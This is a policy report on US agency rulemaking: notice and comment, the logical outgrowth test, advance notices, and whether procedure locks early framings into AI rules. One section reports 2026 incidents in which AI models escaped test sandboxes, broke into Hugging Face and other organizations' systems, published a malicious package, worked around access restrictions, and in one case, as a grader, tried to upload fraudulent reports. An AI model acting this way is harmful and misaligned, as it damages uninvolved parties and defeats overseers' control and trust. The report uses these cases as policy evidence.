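# Administrative procedure and the lock-in of early framings in AI rules

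## How US agencies make rules and what lock-in means

Agencies write most binding federal regulation in the United States. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency power over some subject, and the agency then writes rules that have the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default steps. The agency publishes a proposal, accepts written comments from anyone, considers them, and issues a final rule with an explanation. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. People who object to the rule can challenge it in court.

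Early in the rulemaking process, an agency must describe what it is regulating and what harm it hopes to prevent. If every later step makes that description harder to change, a rule on artificial intelligence could rest on an understanding of the technology that was already outdated when the rule took effect. It is unclear whether this happens and, if it does, whether it results mainly from procedure or from statutes, politics and industry pressure.

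### The life of a rule

Rulemaking was fairly new in 1946. Reeve Bull, then research director of a federal body that studies agency procedure, explained on the Regulatory Transparency Project's panel *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking* that most agencies had until then made policy by deciding individual cases, which set precedents for later ones. A rule is more like legislation because it applies generally and to future conduct. Bull saw two possible purposes for public comment. The clearer one is to give the agency information that it lacks and that companies and ordinary people have. The more disputed one is democratic, to let the public put its views to unelected officials.

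An agency makes rules under a statute, and the statute limits how the agency can describe AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may be able to regulate AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration may be able to regulate AI in aircraft development, but no agency has authority to restrict the most capable general models at the source. An FDA rule on AI will therefore be a rule about medical devices, even if the agency's staff think the real problem lies elsewhere.

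An agency that is unsure what to propose can first ask for input through an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM) or a request for information (RFI). An RFI need not lead to any rule. Section 553 of the APA, which governs ordinary rulemaking, does not mention either document.

The first document that section 553 does require is the notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM). Under the current text in the U.S. Code, the notice must include:

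1. the time, place and nature of the public proceedings;
2. the legal authority for the rule;
3. what the proposed rule would say, in full or in outline, or else only "a description of the subjects and issues involved";
4. the internet address of a plain-language summary of at most 100 words, which Congress added in 2023.

So an agency can satisfy the statute without publishing a draft of the rule. Section 553 also doesn't specify how far the final rule may differ from the proposal. The Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Under the Administrative Procedure Act* explains that courts address this with the logical outgrowth test, which they use to decide whether readers of the proposal could reasonably have anticipated the final rule.

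After the notice, the agency must let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments", and it must issue a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose with the final rule. It must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. There are exceptions, including one for "good cause" that lets an agency skip notice and comment.

An executive order also requires the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, to review significant rules twice, once before the agency publishes the proposal and once before it publishes the final rule. According to Mark and Scher, each review can take up to 90 days, and the comment period usually lasts 30 to 60 days, or 180 for a complex rule. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the reviews and comment period add up to seven or eight months, or about a year for a complex rule. Staff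 need additional months to draft the proposal, read the comments and write the final text.

A court then reviews the rule on the rulemaking record, which is the documents and comments the agency had when it decided. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, a rule fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that is implausible or contradicts the evidence. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves the best reading of the statute, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation.

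### Framing and detail

In this report, a framing is four choices: what the rule regulates (its object), who is responsible for it, what harm counts, and how that harm is measured.

A hypothetical rule might require each lender that scores loan applicants with software to test every year whether the software turns down equally creditworthy people from different groups at different rates. The object of this rule is the scoring software, the responsible party is the lender, the harm is unequal treatment, and the measure is the gap in refusal rates.

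Moving the test from January to June would be a change of detail, as would making lenders keep their records for seven years instead of five. Staff could make either change by editing a line, and the agency's evidence and cost estimates would need almost no revision. But if the agency made the software developer responsible instead of the lender, it would have to check whether its statute covers developers, its cost estimates would be for the wrong firms, and the developers might never have read the proposal.

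The boundary between a rule's details and its object is not always clear. Raising a permitted gap from four percentage points to five probably changes only a detail, but setting a numerical threshold so high that most scoring software falls outside the rule changes the rule's object.

### Three kinds of lock-in

Lock-in means that a framing persists even after knowledge has changed, because replacing it is harder than keeping it. A framing is not locked in if officials keep it because they have looked at the new evidence and still think it is right.

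Suppose researchers find, after the agency proposes its lending rule, that the software has begun to chat with applicants and steer them toward expensive loans. Refusal rates will not show this. The agency might fail to respond for several quite different reasons.

Legal lock-in occurs when a court would strike down a change an agency makes between its proposed and final rules. For example, suppose an agency proposes a rule about lenders' refusal rates, then adds a ban on steering to the final rule. A lender sues, and the judge strikes down the ban because the proposal gave the public no notice that steering was at issue.

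With practical lock-in, the change is lawful but takes time and staff. The agency could publish a second proposal on steering, but that would require another comment period and two more White House reviews. It may also need new data. Mark and Scher note that under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs the budget office's approval before asking ten or more people identical questions, and that the request must explain why the information is necessary and estimate the burden of answering. An agency with a small AI team may decide that its existing rule is good enough.

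Cognitive lock-in occurs when an agency's early framing limits what its staff notice, and it can happen without pressure from courts or budgets. For example, staff who have spent two years on refusal rates, and hired statisticians to measure them, might sort incoming comments under the headings of their own first questionnaire. They would then file a letter about steering under "other" and overlook the alternative it raises without ever deciding to reject it.

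Each kind of lock-in leaves different evidence. Legal lock-in shows up in court opinions, and practical lock-in in calendars and staffing. Cognitive lock-in leaves the least evidence. It also occurs in companies and legislatures that never run a comment period, so finding it in an agency is not enough to implicate procedure without evidence that some procedural step contributed to it.

### The argument in premises

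The case that procedure locks in early framings of AI runs as follows:

1. An agency's early documents choose a framing.
2. Procedure makes it costly to depart from that framing before the rule is final.
3. Once the rule is final, the law limits how far the agency can reinterpret its statute or revise the rule.
4. Knowledge of the risk arrives later than the framing.

AI rules will tend to keep describing what they regulate, and the harm they address, as people saw them before understanding the risk.

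If the premises about documents, procedure and revision hold for AI rules, they hold equally for rules on food labels, where a framing that lasts twenty years may simply provide stability, which regulated firms tend to like. Persistence becomes a problem only if the premise about late knowledge also holds. That premise is a claim about a technology, so legal doctrine can't help us assess it. The argument is also one of degree. It allows for an agency occasionally changing its first framing, but evidence that agencies do so routinely and easily would seriously weaken it.

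Lock-in is different from delay. An agency might fix a poor description in place within months, or it might work slowly and change its mind several times before issuing a final rule. Mark and Scher worry mostly about delay, because they expect algorithms, model designs and safety techniques to advance faster than an agency can write rules about them. Legal scholars use a related term, ossification, for the claim that procedural and judicial demands make rules slow to issue and slow to change.

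### Collingridge's dilemma

The premise about late knowledge comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

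The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reframes this as a tension between knowledge and control. In its account, knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people use it widely and adjust their behavior around it. Control weakens because, by then, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed.

Collingridge was writing about technologies such as nuclear power, and the lock-in argument applies his reasoning to rules. Officials know too little to choose a framing well while they can still choose it freely. By the time they know more, the proposal, the record and perhaps a court judgment make the framing hard to change. The two problems can also make each other worse, because firms that have built compliance departments around one framing have a reason to defend it.

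Societies have controlled some new technologies despite the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites air pollution, where the machines were new but the pollutants were familiar, and civil aviation, where engineers could build in several layers of protection and a fairly small number of competent organizations ran the systems. It finds risks harder to manage when the causal mechanism is newly identified, when the danger depends heavily on how people respond to the innovation, or when the technology is a diffuse and weakly defined capability. General-purpose AI seems to fit the last description, so the easier cases may be poor guides to it.

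Genus and Stirling list the remedies Collingridge proposed, including keeping several technical options open and preferring corrigible technologies, meaning ones in which people can find and correct mistakes. Applied to rules, these remedies would favor framings that an agency can easily revise.

### What officials asked in 2023 and what happened in 2026

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, ran one of the 2023 federal consultations on AI, and its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) took comments until 12 June. The request concerned assurance, which NTIA described as reliable evidence for outsiders that AI systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". Its topics included the data access that audits require, ways to encourage credible assurance, and the different approaches that sectors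 such as employment or health care might need. NTIA also encouraged commenters to match their comments to its questions, a small example of how a procedural step could contribute to cognitive lock-in.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models had broken out of their test environment during an internal test of hacking ability. The environment had no direct internet access, only a proxy for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its servers and took the solutions from its production database. OpenAI concluded that capabilities it had treated as theoretical apply in real-world settings.

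The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

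More cases followed in the autumn. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved sites run by US government agencies, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. By 16 October OpenAI had listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one incident, a model OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

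The four parts of a framing now differ considerably from those of 2023. The object is now an agent under test or in internal use, and the victim may be an organization with no connection to the system. An outside testing contractor may share responsibility with the developer. Audits still matter, but so do sealed test environments and continuous monitoring. An audit that relies on an AI grader also has a new weakness.

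The contrast is limited because NTIA was asking questions rather than proposing a rule, and the word "safe" is broad enough to cover a break-in. The general idea that AI systems might act against their developers' wishes also predated 2026, though documented experience of it came late. As late as September 2025, Mark and Scher could write that there had been no demonstration of AI destruction. The 2026 incidents fall well short of destruction, but they gave officials real intrusions to examine. If an agency had published a complex proposal in June 2023 and used the full comment period and final White House review, it could have finished the rule about two years before the Hugging Face break-in, not counting drafting time.

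Even the developers' account of the new harm changed. In July Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure, a badly configured test, than to a failure of the model's alignment. On 9 September it called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. When its researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer the setting was real, the model still took offensive actions. An agency that had published a proposal about misconfigured test environments in mid-August, with 60 days for comment, would have learned of the reassessment before the comment period was half over.

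## How far a final rule may depart from its proposal

An agency that learns something important during its comment period will want to use it in the final rule. Courts encourage this up to a point, so legal lock-in at this stage depends on how far they let the final rule differ from the proposal.

The logical outgrowth test limits how far a final rule may depart from its proposal. Federal appeals courts, not Congress, have developed the test case by case since 1974. The D.C. Circuit has supplied much of the detail because it hears so many challenges to federal agencies.

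### From Boston parking to the Supreme Court

The phrase first appeared in *South Terminal Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 1974 First Circuit decision. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed to cut car pollution in Boston. In July 1973 it proposed a $5 surcharge on morning parking downtown and on daytime parking at Logan Airport, along with a sticker system that would keep each car off the roads inside the Route 128 expressway one day in five. People at the public hearing attacked both ideas, and in November EPA dropped them. Its final plan froze the number of parking spaces in parts of the region, cut employee parking and required two vehicle inspections a year instead of one.

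The court rejected the challengers' claim that they had no meaningful warning of this plan. EPA had mentioned "effective reductions" in parking spaces as an alternative, and speakers at the hearing had repeatedly debated that choice. The court found the changes substantial but "in character with the original scheme", and said nobody could insist that a rule "remain frozen in its vestigal form". A stricter approach would penalize an agency for learning from comments by requiring another round each time it did. The court contrasted EPA's broad notice with one from an earlier case, in which an agency had announced new standards for testing a car part without making clear that it might also change the performance criteria.

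The D.C. Circuit explained the reasons for the test in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). According to the Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum*, the court identified three purposes of notice: to expose a rule to criticism from many kinds of people, to treat affected parties fairly, and to let them put evidence in the record that a court will later need. Whether an agency gave enough notice depends on how well the notice served those purposes.

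The case also shows how fine the line can be. EPA wanted to let small refineries put more lead in gasoline than large ones, and it had asked how to stop them from using this to expand. The final rule added that a refinery did not count as small if it had recently produced more than 10,000 barrels a day or if a large refiner had recently owned it. The court upheld the production condition because readers knew that EPA was looking for loopholes in its production limit. It struck down the ownership condition, which EPA had taken from a single comment. To learn of it, a small refiner in Montana would have had to pay lawyers to read more than 1,100 comments. The court held that notice has to come from the agency, not from a public comment.

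In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Supreme Court said the purpose of the requirement was "fair notice". The Labor Department had proposed to give federal wage protections to home-care workers employed by outside agencies, but then exempted those workers. The Court thought readers should have foreseen this, since an agency may always decide against its own proposal.

### What courts ask

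In practice courts ask some version of these questions:

- Should readers have anticipated the change?
- Did the agency ask about it in the notice, or otherwise make clear that it was considering it?
- Would a new comment period give people their first chance to raise objections that might persuade the agency?

One specific question in a proposal can give adequate notice of a requirement that the proposal does not spell out. In a 2007 case about truck drivers' rest, regulators had asked whether a driver who spends seven or more hours in the truck's sleeping berth should still need a second rest period. The final rule required a second period of at least two hours. The truckers objected that the proposal had not mentioned two hours, but the D.C. Circuit held that the question gave adequate notice.

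Courts have accepted much vaguer questions as adequate notice. In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had proposed to limit lead in workplace air to 100 micrograms per cubic meter, then adopted a limit of 50. OSHA had never mentioned 50, but it had asked whether 100 left an appropriate margin of safety, and the majority thought this enough to warn industry that the limit might be lower. A dissenting judge called that "a plain absurdity", because in thousands of pages of submissions nobody had offered evidence on whether companies could afford to meet the lower limit.

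An agency can more easily defend a final rule that does less than it proposed. In a 1994 case, the Federal Railroad Administration had proposed to regulate "all aspects" of safety for workers on railroad bridges, then left part of the job to OSHA. The D.C. Circuit upheld this because the agency had raised the question of who should regulate what in its notice. One judge agreed only reluctantly, saying that the court had stretched its precedents almost to breaking point. Herz (2003), in *Rulemaking*, a review of that year's decisions, describes another case in which the D.C. Circuit treated a less sweeping final rule as a "natural subset" of the proposal. An agency can also usually choose a figure between those it has proposed. EPA had analyzed limits of 20, 40 and 80 micrograms per liter for a radioactive contaminant in drinking water and then chose 30. Herz considers it "simply goofy" to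 object that this limit was not a logical outgrowth of the proposal.

Some judges also consider who is challenging the rule. In a 2003 dairy case that Herz discusses, the Seventh Circuit admitted that the notice was gobbledygook to an outsider, but it found that the challengers had notice because they were dairies and understood the jargon. If other courts followed this approach, a large AI developer might have trouble claiming that a technical notice had confused it. A hospital or school that uses the developer's product could make that claim more credibly.

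### Changes that failed

*Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985) concerned the Agriculture Department's revision of the list of foods available through a nutrition program for women, infants and children. The department's proposal discussed the sugar in several foods and left flavored milk on the list. After commenters objected to the milk, the department removed it. The Fourth Circuit ruled for the chocolate makers. It accepted that approving something in a proposal can sometimes warn people that the agency might change its mind. But this department had named the foods that concerned it, so readers could only conclude that flavored milk would stay on the list.

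The Labor Department lost more decisively in *Kooritzky v. Reich* (1994). Employers need a labor certification before they can sponsor certain foreign workers for visas. The department had announced that it would leave its rule on these certifications alone, but it then issued an interim rule that stopped employers from transferring a certification to another worker if the original worker dropped out. The D.C. Circuit found "not the merest hint" of this change in the proposal and observed that something cannot be a logical outgrowth of nothing.

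*CSX Transportation v. Surface Transportation Board* (2009) concerned a smaller change. The board, which regulates railroads, had proposed to let parties in certain rate disputes use one year of freight data, but its final rule allowed four. The D.C. Circuit held that the public should not have to "divine" an agency's "unspoken thoughts".

Courts upheld a halving of the lead that workers may breathe, a change with major consequences for industry, but struck down a fairly technical change from one year of data to four. The test therefore depends mostly on whether the agency raised the issue, not on whether the change affects the rule's framing or its details.

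Changes to what a rule covers are especially vulnerable to legal challenge, because agencies tend to ask about choices within their framing and take the framing itself for granted. In *Shell Oil v. EPA* (1991), EPA had expanded its definition of hazardous waste to cover mixtures and treatment residues that its proposal had not mentioned. It lost, even though it pointed to comments that seemed to anticipate the expansion. In *GPA Midstream Association v. Department of Transportation* (2023), the federal pipeline regulator had required automatic or remote-controlled shut-off valves on some new pipelines. Its final rule included gathering lines, although it had studied the costs and benefits only for transmission lines. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the agency because it had published no data or analysis on gathering lines for anyone to criticize.

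### The drone rule

A technology rule can still change a great deal between proposal and final version. On 31 December 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed requiring drones to identify themselves during flight, and published the final rule on 15 January 2021, according to the law review comment *Brennan v. Dickson* (2023). The proposal relied heavily on drones sending their identity and location over the internet. After receiving more than 53,000 public comments, the FAA switched to local radio broadcasts. Inside Unmanned Systems, a trade magazine, called this arguably the most significant change and reported that it surprised many people. In DroneXL's *FAA's Remote ID for Drones Upheld in Court* (2022), the drone-policy lawyer Brendan Schulman described the original idea as expensive and very invasive of pilots' privacy, and credited the commenters with getting a better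 rule.

Tyler Brennan, a drone user and retailer, challenged the rule in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022). According to Midpage's summary, *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), his notice argument concerned two changes. The FAA had favored measuring the operator's control station's altitude by air pressure, but the final rule required GPS. The FAA also replaced an internet-based option for older drones with a radio module that owners could attach.

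The D.C. Circuit rejected both complaints. The FAA had asked whether to require both kinds of altitude measurement, and other commenters had responded by discussing the accuracy of GPS. The FAA had also explained that any add-on module would have to meet the rule's identification requirements, which in the proposal covered radio as well as the internet. Anyone worried that a radio module would interfere with a drone's other signals could have raised this in a comment.

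The FAA replaced a central part of the technical design of its drone identification rule in about a year, mainly because of comments, and the court allowed the change. This is good evidence against a strong version of the lock-in argument, but weaker evidence against the lock-in of framing. Although the FAA changed how a drone transmits its identity, the rule still covered the same machines, put duties on the same people and responded to the same safety and security concerns.

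### Are courts growing stricter?

The leading recent example of a final rule that departed too far from its proposal concerns electric cars. In *State of Iowa v. Chris Wright* (Benton, 2025), the Eighth Circuit ruled against the Department of Energy, which sets the formula for converting an electric car's energy use into miles per gallon. The result depends partly on how efficiently power plants generate electricity. In April 2023 the department proposed to average its forecasts for the power grid from 2027 through 2031. Commenters objected that people drive cars for much longer than that. In March 2024 the department adopted a calculation that extends 40 years ahead and gives more weight to the years in which owners drive the most. The proposed conversion figure was 23,160 watt-hours per gallon. The final figure for 2030 onward was 28,996, which credits an electric car with about 25% more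 miles per gallon.

The department had asked for comments on its forecasting method and had discussed several alternatives. None of them used the lifetime of the cars, which the department had mentioned only once, far from its request for comment. One commenter, the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, had proposed nearly the method that the department later adopted, but that didn't help the department, because an agency "cannot bootstrap notice from a comment". The challengers also easily showed that the violation had hurt them, since they only had to raise enough uncertainty about whether their comments would have had some effect.

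This is close to a pure case of legal lock-in. The department learned from the public that its time window was too short and corrected the measure, but it lost in court on that correction, even though the court agreed that the statute allowed the new method. The notice violation alone might not have led the court to vacate the rule. Benton cited an earlier case in which the Eighth Circuit had left a rule in force despite a notice violation, but he vacated all of this one because the department had also exceeded its statutory authority by keeping an older multiplier for a few years. The ruling revived the department's regulation from 2000, which contains the same multiplier.

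Other recent decisions do little to clarify the test because they concerned different issues. In July 2025, the Eighth Circuit threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on canceling subscriptions because the commission had skipped an early cost analysis. The Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled in August against an Energy Department regulation on stoves and other cooking appliances, which the department had issued without advance notice or a chance to comment. In July 2026, Rao (2026), writing for the D.C. Circuit, upheld EPA's decision to give steel mills more time to meet emission standards. EPA had first issued the extension as an interim rule and made it final after receiving comments.

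These cases show that courts, at least in two circuits, are willing to void whole rules over procedure, but not that the logical outgrowth test has become stricter. The court in Benton relied on standards that courts had used for decades, and the 2009 rail data case, where the central dispute was also how many years an agency would count, had reached the same result.

### An invented chatbot rule

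In an invented example, an agency proposes that any company releasing a chatbot to the public must first test it for false answers in six subjects, such as medicine and voting, and publish the results. The agency estimates the cost for companies that sell chatbots and asks whether six is the right number of subjects. After reading the comments, it considers four changes.

The agency could almost certainly cut the tests from six subjects to three, because it proposed all six and asked about the number. A voters' group could sue over the loss of the voting test, but it would have known that the test was up for discussion. It would have a better case if it argued that the agency gave a poor reason for the cut.

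Commenters might persuade the agency that tests before release miss most errors, and that companies should instead report false answers that users receive after release. The rule would still cover the same product, company and harm, but it would measure the harm differently and at a different time. If the agency had asked whether reporting after release might work better, this change would probably be allowed, as EPA's switch from parking charges to a parking freeze was.

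Without such a question, the outcome looks doubtful. EPA lets manufacturers pay a penalty when an engine misses an emission standard, but only under certain conditions. One was that substantial work "will be required" to meet the standard. EPA changed this to "is required", so that past work could count. In *Daimler Trucks v. EPA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit struck down the change because EPA had given no sign that it was considering it. In the chatbot case, companies could add that they would have objected to the cost of monitoring users' conversations, or to the loss of privacy.

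**Coverage of agents that act online.** Agents are AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or buying goods. Adding them to the final rule would probably fail for the same reasons that coverage of gathering lines did. The agency would have no cost estimates for agents, and a test for false answers would not detect a break-in. Comments urging the agency to cover agents would not cure the lack of notice. The agency's best argument is that many chatbots can also act online, so the companies involved had read the proposal. That might justify testing whether a chatbot truthfully reports what it has done on a user's behalf, but the argument would be hard to extend to agents that never chat with the public.

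Extending the final rule to models used only inside a company would be the clearest case of departing too far from the proposal. The proposed duty begins when a company releases a chatbot, and these models never reach the public. A bank that had built a model for its own staff could have concluded from the first line of the proposal that the rule would not apply to it. Even a chatbot developer, which had good reason to read the whole proposal, would have had no reason to comment on its internal systems.

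The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved agents, many of which were being tested internally. An agency partway through this hypothetical rulemaking could have read those disclosures and lawfully cut the tests it had proposed, or perhaps postponed them. It could not have extended the final rule to the new danger without seeking public comment again. In general, the legal test makes it easier to narrow a rule than to expand it, reasonably enough, because the people newly covered would have had no chance to object.

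### Can an agency list everything?

The agency could avoid much of this trouble by asking more questions in its proposal. A paragraph asking whether the rule should also cover agents and internal models, and how to test them, would have made both changes much safer. In the workplace lead case, the court said OSHA would have served everyone better by listing two or more alternatives and inviting comments on each. This is a strong objection to the lock-in argument for changes that officials can foresee, because adding a paragraph takes little effort.

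Naming alternatives works less well as general protection for any later change. In *Small Refiner*, EPA argued that it had told the public it might make unspecified changes to its definition of a small refinery, but the court found this notice too general. An agency must describe its alternatives with "reasonable specificity" so that people know what to comment on. In the Boston case, EPA had also warned that its final regulations might differ in important ways, but it had named the parking alternatives as well. Naming several alternatives protects only those alternatives and close variants of them, as the Energy Department discovered. An agency that listed 20 possible objects for an AI rule and analyzed none of them might also have trouble under the pipeline decision, which requires an agency to disclose the critical information behind a proposal in time for comment. Analyzing each alternative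 properly takes staff time, which is again a source of practical lock-in.

The more basic problem is that officials can only list what they have thought of. An agency writing in 2023 could easily have asked about AI systems that take actions, but it is much less likely to have asked whether a model being tested might break into another company's servers to find the answers to the test.

### The objection from the text

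Other critics argue that courts should not have invented the test. Read literally, section 553 allows an agency to give a description of the "subjects and issues involved". An agency could therefore announce a rulemaking on false answers by chatbots, describe the main issues, and then adopt any sensible rule on that subject. The Transportation Department calls the test "a judicially created interpretation".

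Supreme Court decisions on related questions give this criticism some support. According to Midpage's summary, *Vermont Yankee* (1978) established that agencies need not adopt procedures beyond those in the APA. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers* (2015), the Court used that principle to abolish a D.C. Circuit doctrine that required an agency to go through notice and comment before changing a settled interpretation of its own regulation. In *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020), the Court rejected a lower court's demand that agencies prove they had kept an open mind about comments, because the APA's text contains no such requirement.

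Defenders of the test can answer that it interprets the statute's text. Describing the issues does little good unless people learn enough to comment, and their comments do little good if the final rule deals with something else. Benton takes roughly this approach. Its test is whether the notice was "sufficiently descriptive" of the subjects and issues for people to offer informed criticism. The Supreme Court also spoke of fair notice in *Long Island Care*, nearly 30 years after *Vermont Yankee*, and did not suggest any conflict with that earlier decision.

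This answer seems right about the core of the test. It is less convincing about the further requirement that an agency describe the range of alternatives it is considering, which is hard to find in the text of section 553. In the Iowa case, Benton applied that requirement only a few pages after quoting *Little Sisters* for the principle that courts should not impose limits the text does not support. He quoted it in discussing the energy statute and did not apply it to the notice rules.

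A literal reading would only partly help the hypothetical chatbot agency. The agency could replace testing before release with reports afterward, since both address false answers by chatbots. It could probably also cover chatbots that a company uses only internally, if it had described its subject without mentioning release. It would still have trouble covering AI agents, because it had told the public that its subject was chatbots. Even on the critics' view, an agency's first description of what it is regulating would constrain it.

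### What a supplemental notice costs

If a change might fail the test, the agency can publish a supplemental notice of proposed rulemaking and take comments on the new version. The Department of Transportation advises considering this when the final rule will differ materially from the proposal, when the agency has new information, or when circumstances have changed. An agency with enough time can therefore usually avoid legal lock-in.

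By Mark and Scher's figures, another White House review and comment period can add four to five months, and drafting and analysis can add far more. In February 2002 the FAA proposed what it called a clarification that its drug and alcohol testing rules cover everyone who does safety work for an airline, including subcontractors' employees. Commenters replied that the change would have real economic effects. The FAA evaluated those effects and published a supplemental notice with the same proposed wording in May 2004, almost two years after the first comment period had closed. The extra notice helped the FAA when repair companies sued. The D.C. Circuit held in 2007 that the companies could hardly claim ignorance after the FAA had made a special effort to hear from them.

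An agency can also use a second notice to account for new technology. While EPA was working on emission limits for handheld engines, the manufacturer Deere announced a fuel injection system that promised much cleaner two-stroke engines (D.C. Circuit 2001). In July 1999 EPA published a supplemental proposal with limits based on that system and three other technologies. If the lock-in argument is right, such revisions should be rare, but EPA made this one through the ordinary procedure.

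Starting over completely takes even longer. The Energy Department first proposed a permanent formula for electric cars in 1994, which included a factor for the scarcity of each fuel. Commenters criticized the factor, and the department eventually agreed that it rested on faulty assumptions. The department proposed a different formula in July 1999 and made it final in June 2000, more than six years after the original proposal.

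The invented chatbot agency could also issue the testing rule as proposed and open a separate rulemaking on agents. The public would get some protection sooner, and a lawsuit over the agent rule would not endanger the chatbot tests. But the older framing would take effect first, and companies would begin building compliance programs around it while the agency was still drafting its second proposal.

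## What advance notices and requests for information settle

A supplemental notice comes after an agency has committed itself to a proposal. Before it has a proposal, an agency can ask questions through an advance notice or a request for information (RFI), and the law places almost no limits on it at that stage. Courts apply the logical outgrowth test by comparing the final rule with the proposed rule, not with anything earlier. Most agencies could therefore ask about chatbots in an advance notice and then propose a rule about AI agents, and a lawsuit based only on that mismatch would almost certainly fail.

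An agency can also drop the subject after issuing an advance notice or a request for information. In March 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued an advance notice on subscription marketing. According to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026), the commission may follow it with a proposed rule, specific amendments or nothing. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy requested information on AI regulation in September 2025, it stated in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, that a response would create no binding commitment to pursue the ideas in it.

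The public can also raise an issue without waiting for an agency to ask the right question. *Democratizing Rule Development* (Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, 2021) explains that the APA lets anyone petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, and that the agency must answer within a reasonable time. Petitions are a fairly weak tool, because courts review refusals with unusual deference.

At most agencies, therefore, legal lock-in can't begin with an advance notice or request for information. If these documents fix framings, they do it by directing the agency's later work or by affecting how its officials think.

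### What early commenters change

The most direct evidence comes from Naughton, Schmid and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding commenter influence during agency rule development*. They analyzed almost 500 comments and 36 Department of Transportation rules, all of which began with an advance notice, and interviewed agency officials face to face. They found that early commenters strongly influenced the agenda, affected the content of later regulations, and helped to stop regulations they did not want. They concluded that these "early-bird" commenters are well placed to frame the debate as a rule moves forward.

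The sample averages about 14 comments per rule, so a single well-prepared letter could matter a good deal. But since every rule in the sample began with an advance notice, the study cannot isolate what the notice added. The same companies might have had the same influence by telephone if the department had gone straight to a proposal. Agencies also presumably issue advance notices when they are unsure what to do, and unsure officials are easier to persuade. Separating these effects would require comparing these rules with similar ones that had no advance notice.

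The finding only partly supports the lock-in argument. If commenters can change or stop a rule, the agency's first description can give way to outside pressure. A framing may still persist, but it would be the early commenters' framing.

### The years before a proposal

Advance notices are the public part of a long and mostly private stage of rulemaking. *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* (Nou and Stiglitz 2016) cites a study of 42 rules by the political scientist William West, who found that agencies took more than four years on average to develop the proposal. At that pace, an agency that had started work on an AI proposal in April 2023, when the Commerce Department's NTIA published its questions on AI accountability, would publish the proposal in the spring of 2027.

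The four-year figure doesn't show that early framings survive. Staff can rewrite an unpublished draft as often as they like without legal risk, so a long drafting stage gives them time to learn as well as to become attached to their work.

Outsiders often do not know that a draft exists. Agencies are supposed to list their planned rules twice a year in the public Unified Agenda, but Nou and Stiglitz found that about 70% of the rules proposed from 1983 to 2014 had not appeared there before publication. West found, partly from interviews with officials, that agencies routinely talked with interested groups while drafting. He described these contacts as "informal and idiosyncratic", with few of the guarantees of openness that come with a comment period.

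Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters measured who gets this kind of access, using the files of 90 EPA rulemakings on hazardous air pollutants. According to Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski's account of the study, industry had on average at least 170 times as many recorded informal contacts with EPA before the proposal as public interest groups had, and more than ten times as many as state regulators. Once EPA published its proposals, businesses submitted 81% of the comments, a much smaller imbalance. Kimberly Krawiec found a similar pattern for the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account. The financial industry accounted for about 93% of contacts with federal agencies while they developed the proposal.

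These figures measure access, not influence over a framing. The air pollution numbers also have a partly innocent explanation. The statute required EPA to base its limits for existing plants on the best-performing 12% of them, and EPA could hardly do that without data from the plants' owners. An agency writing rules for the most capable AI models would be in a similar position, since developers hold most of the information about how their models behave. It might absorb the developers' view of the problem along with their data.

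This is a serious alternative to the procedural explanation. The APA regulates what an agency does from the proposal onward but very little of what it does in the years before, so the most unequal contacts occur where there is the least procedure. An advance notice might even reduce the inequality, because everyone else at least learns from it that the agency is working on the subject.

### Why a finished proposal is hard to change

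Many people who take part in rulemaking believe that agencies rarely make major changes after publishing a proposal. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA, compared notice and comment to Kabuki theater, a stylized display of something that really happens elsewhere. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski collect several reasons why agencies might rarely make major changes at that stage.

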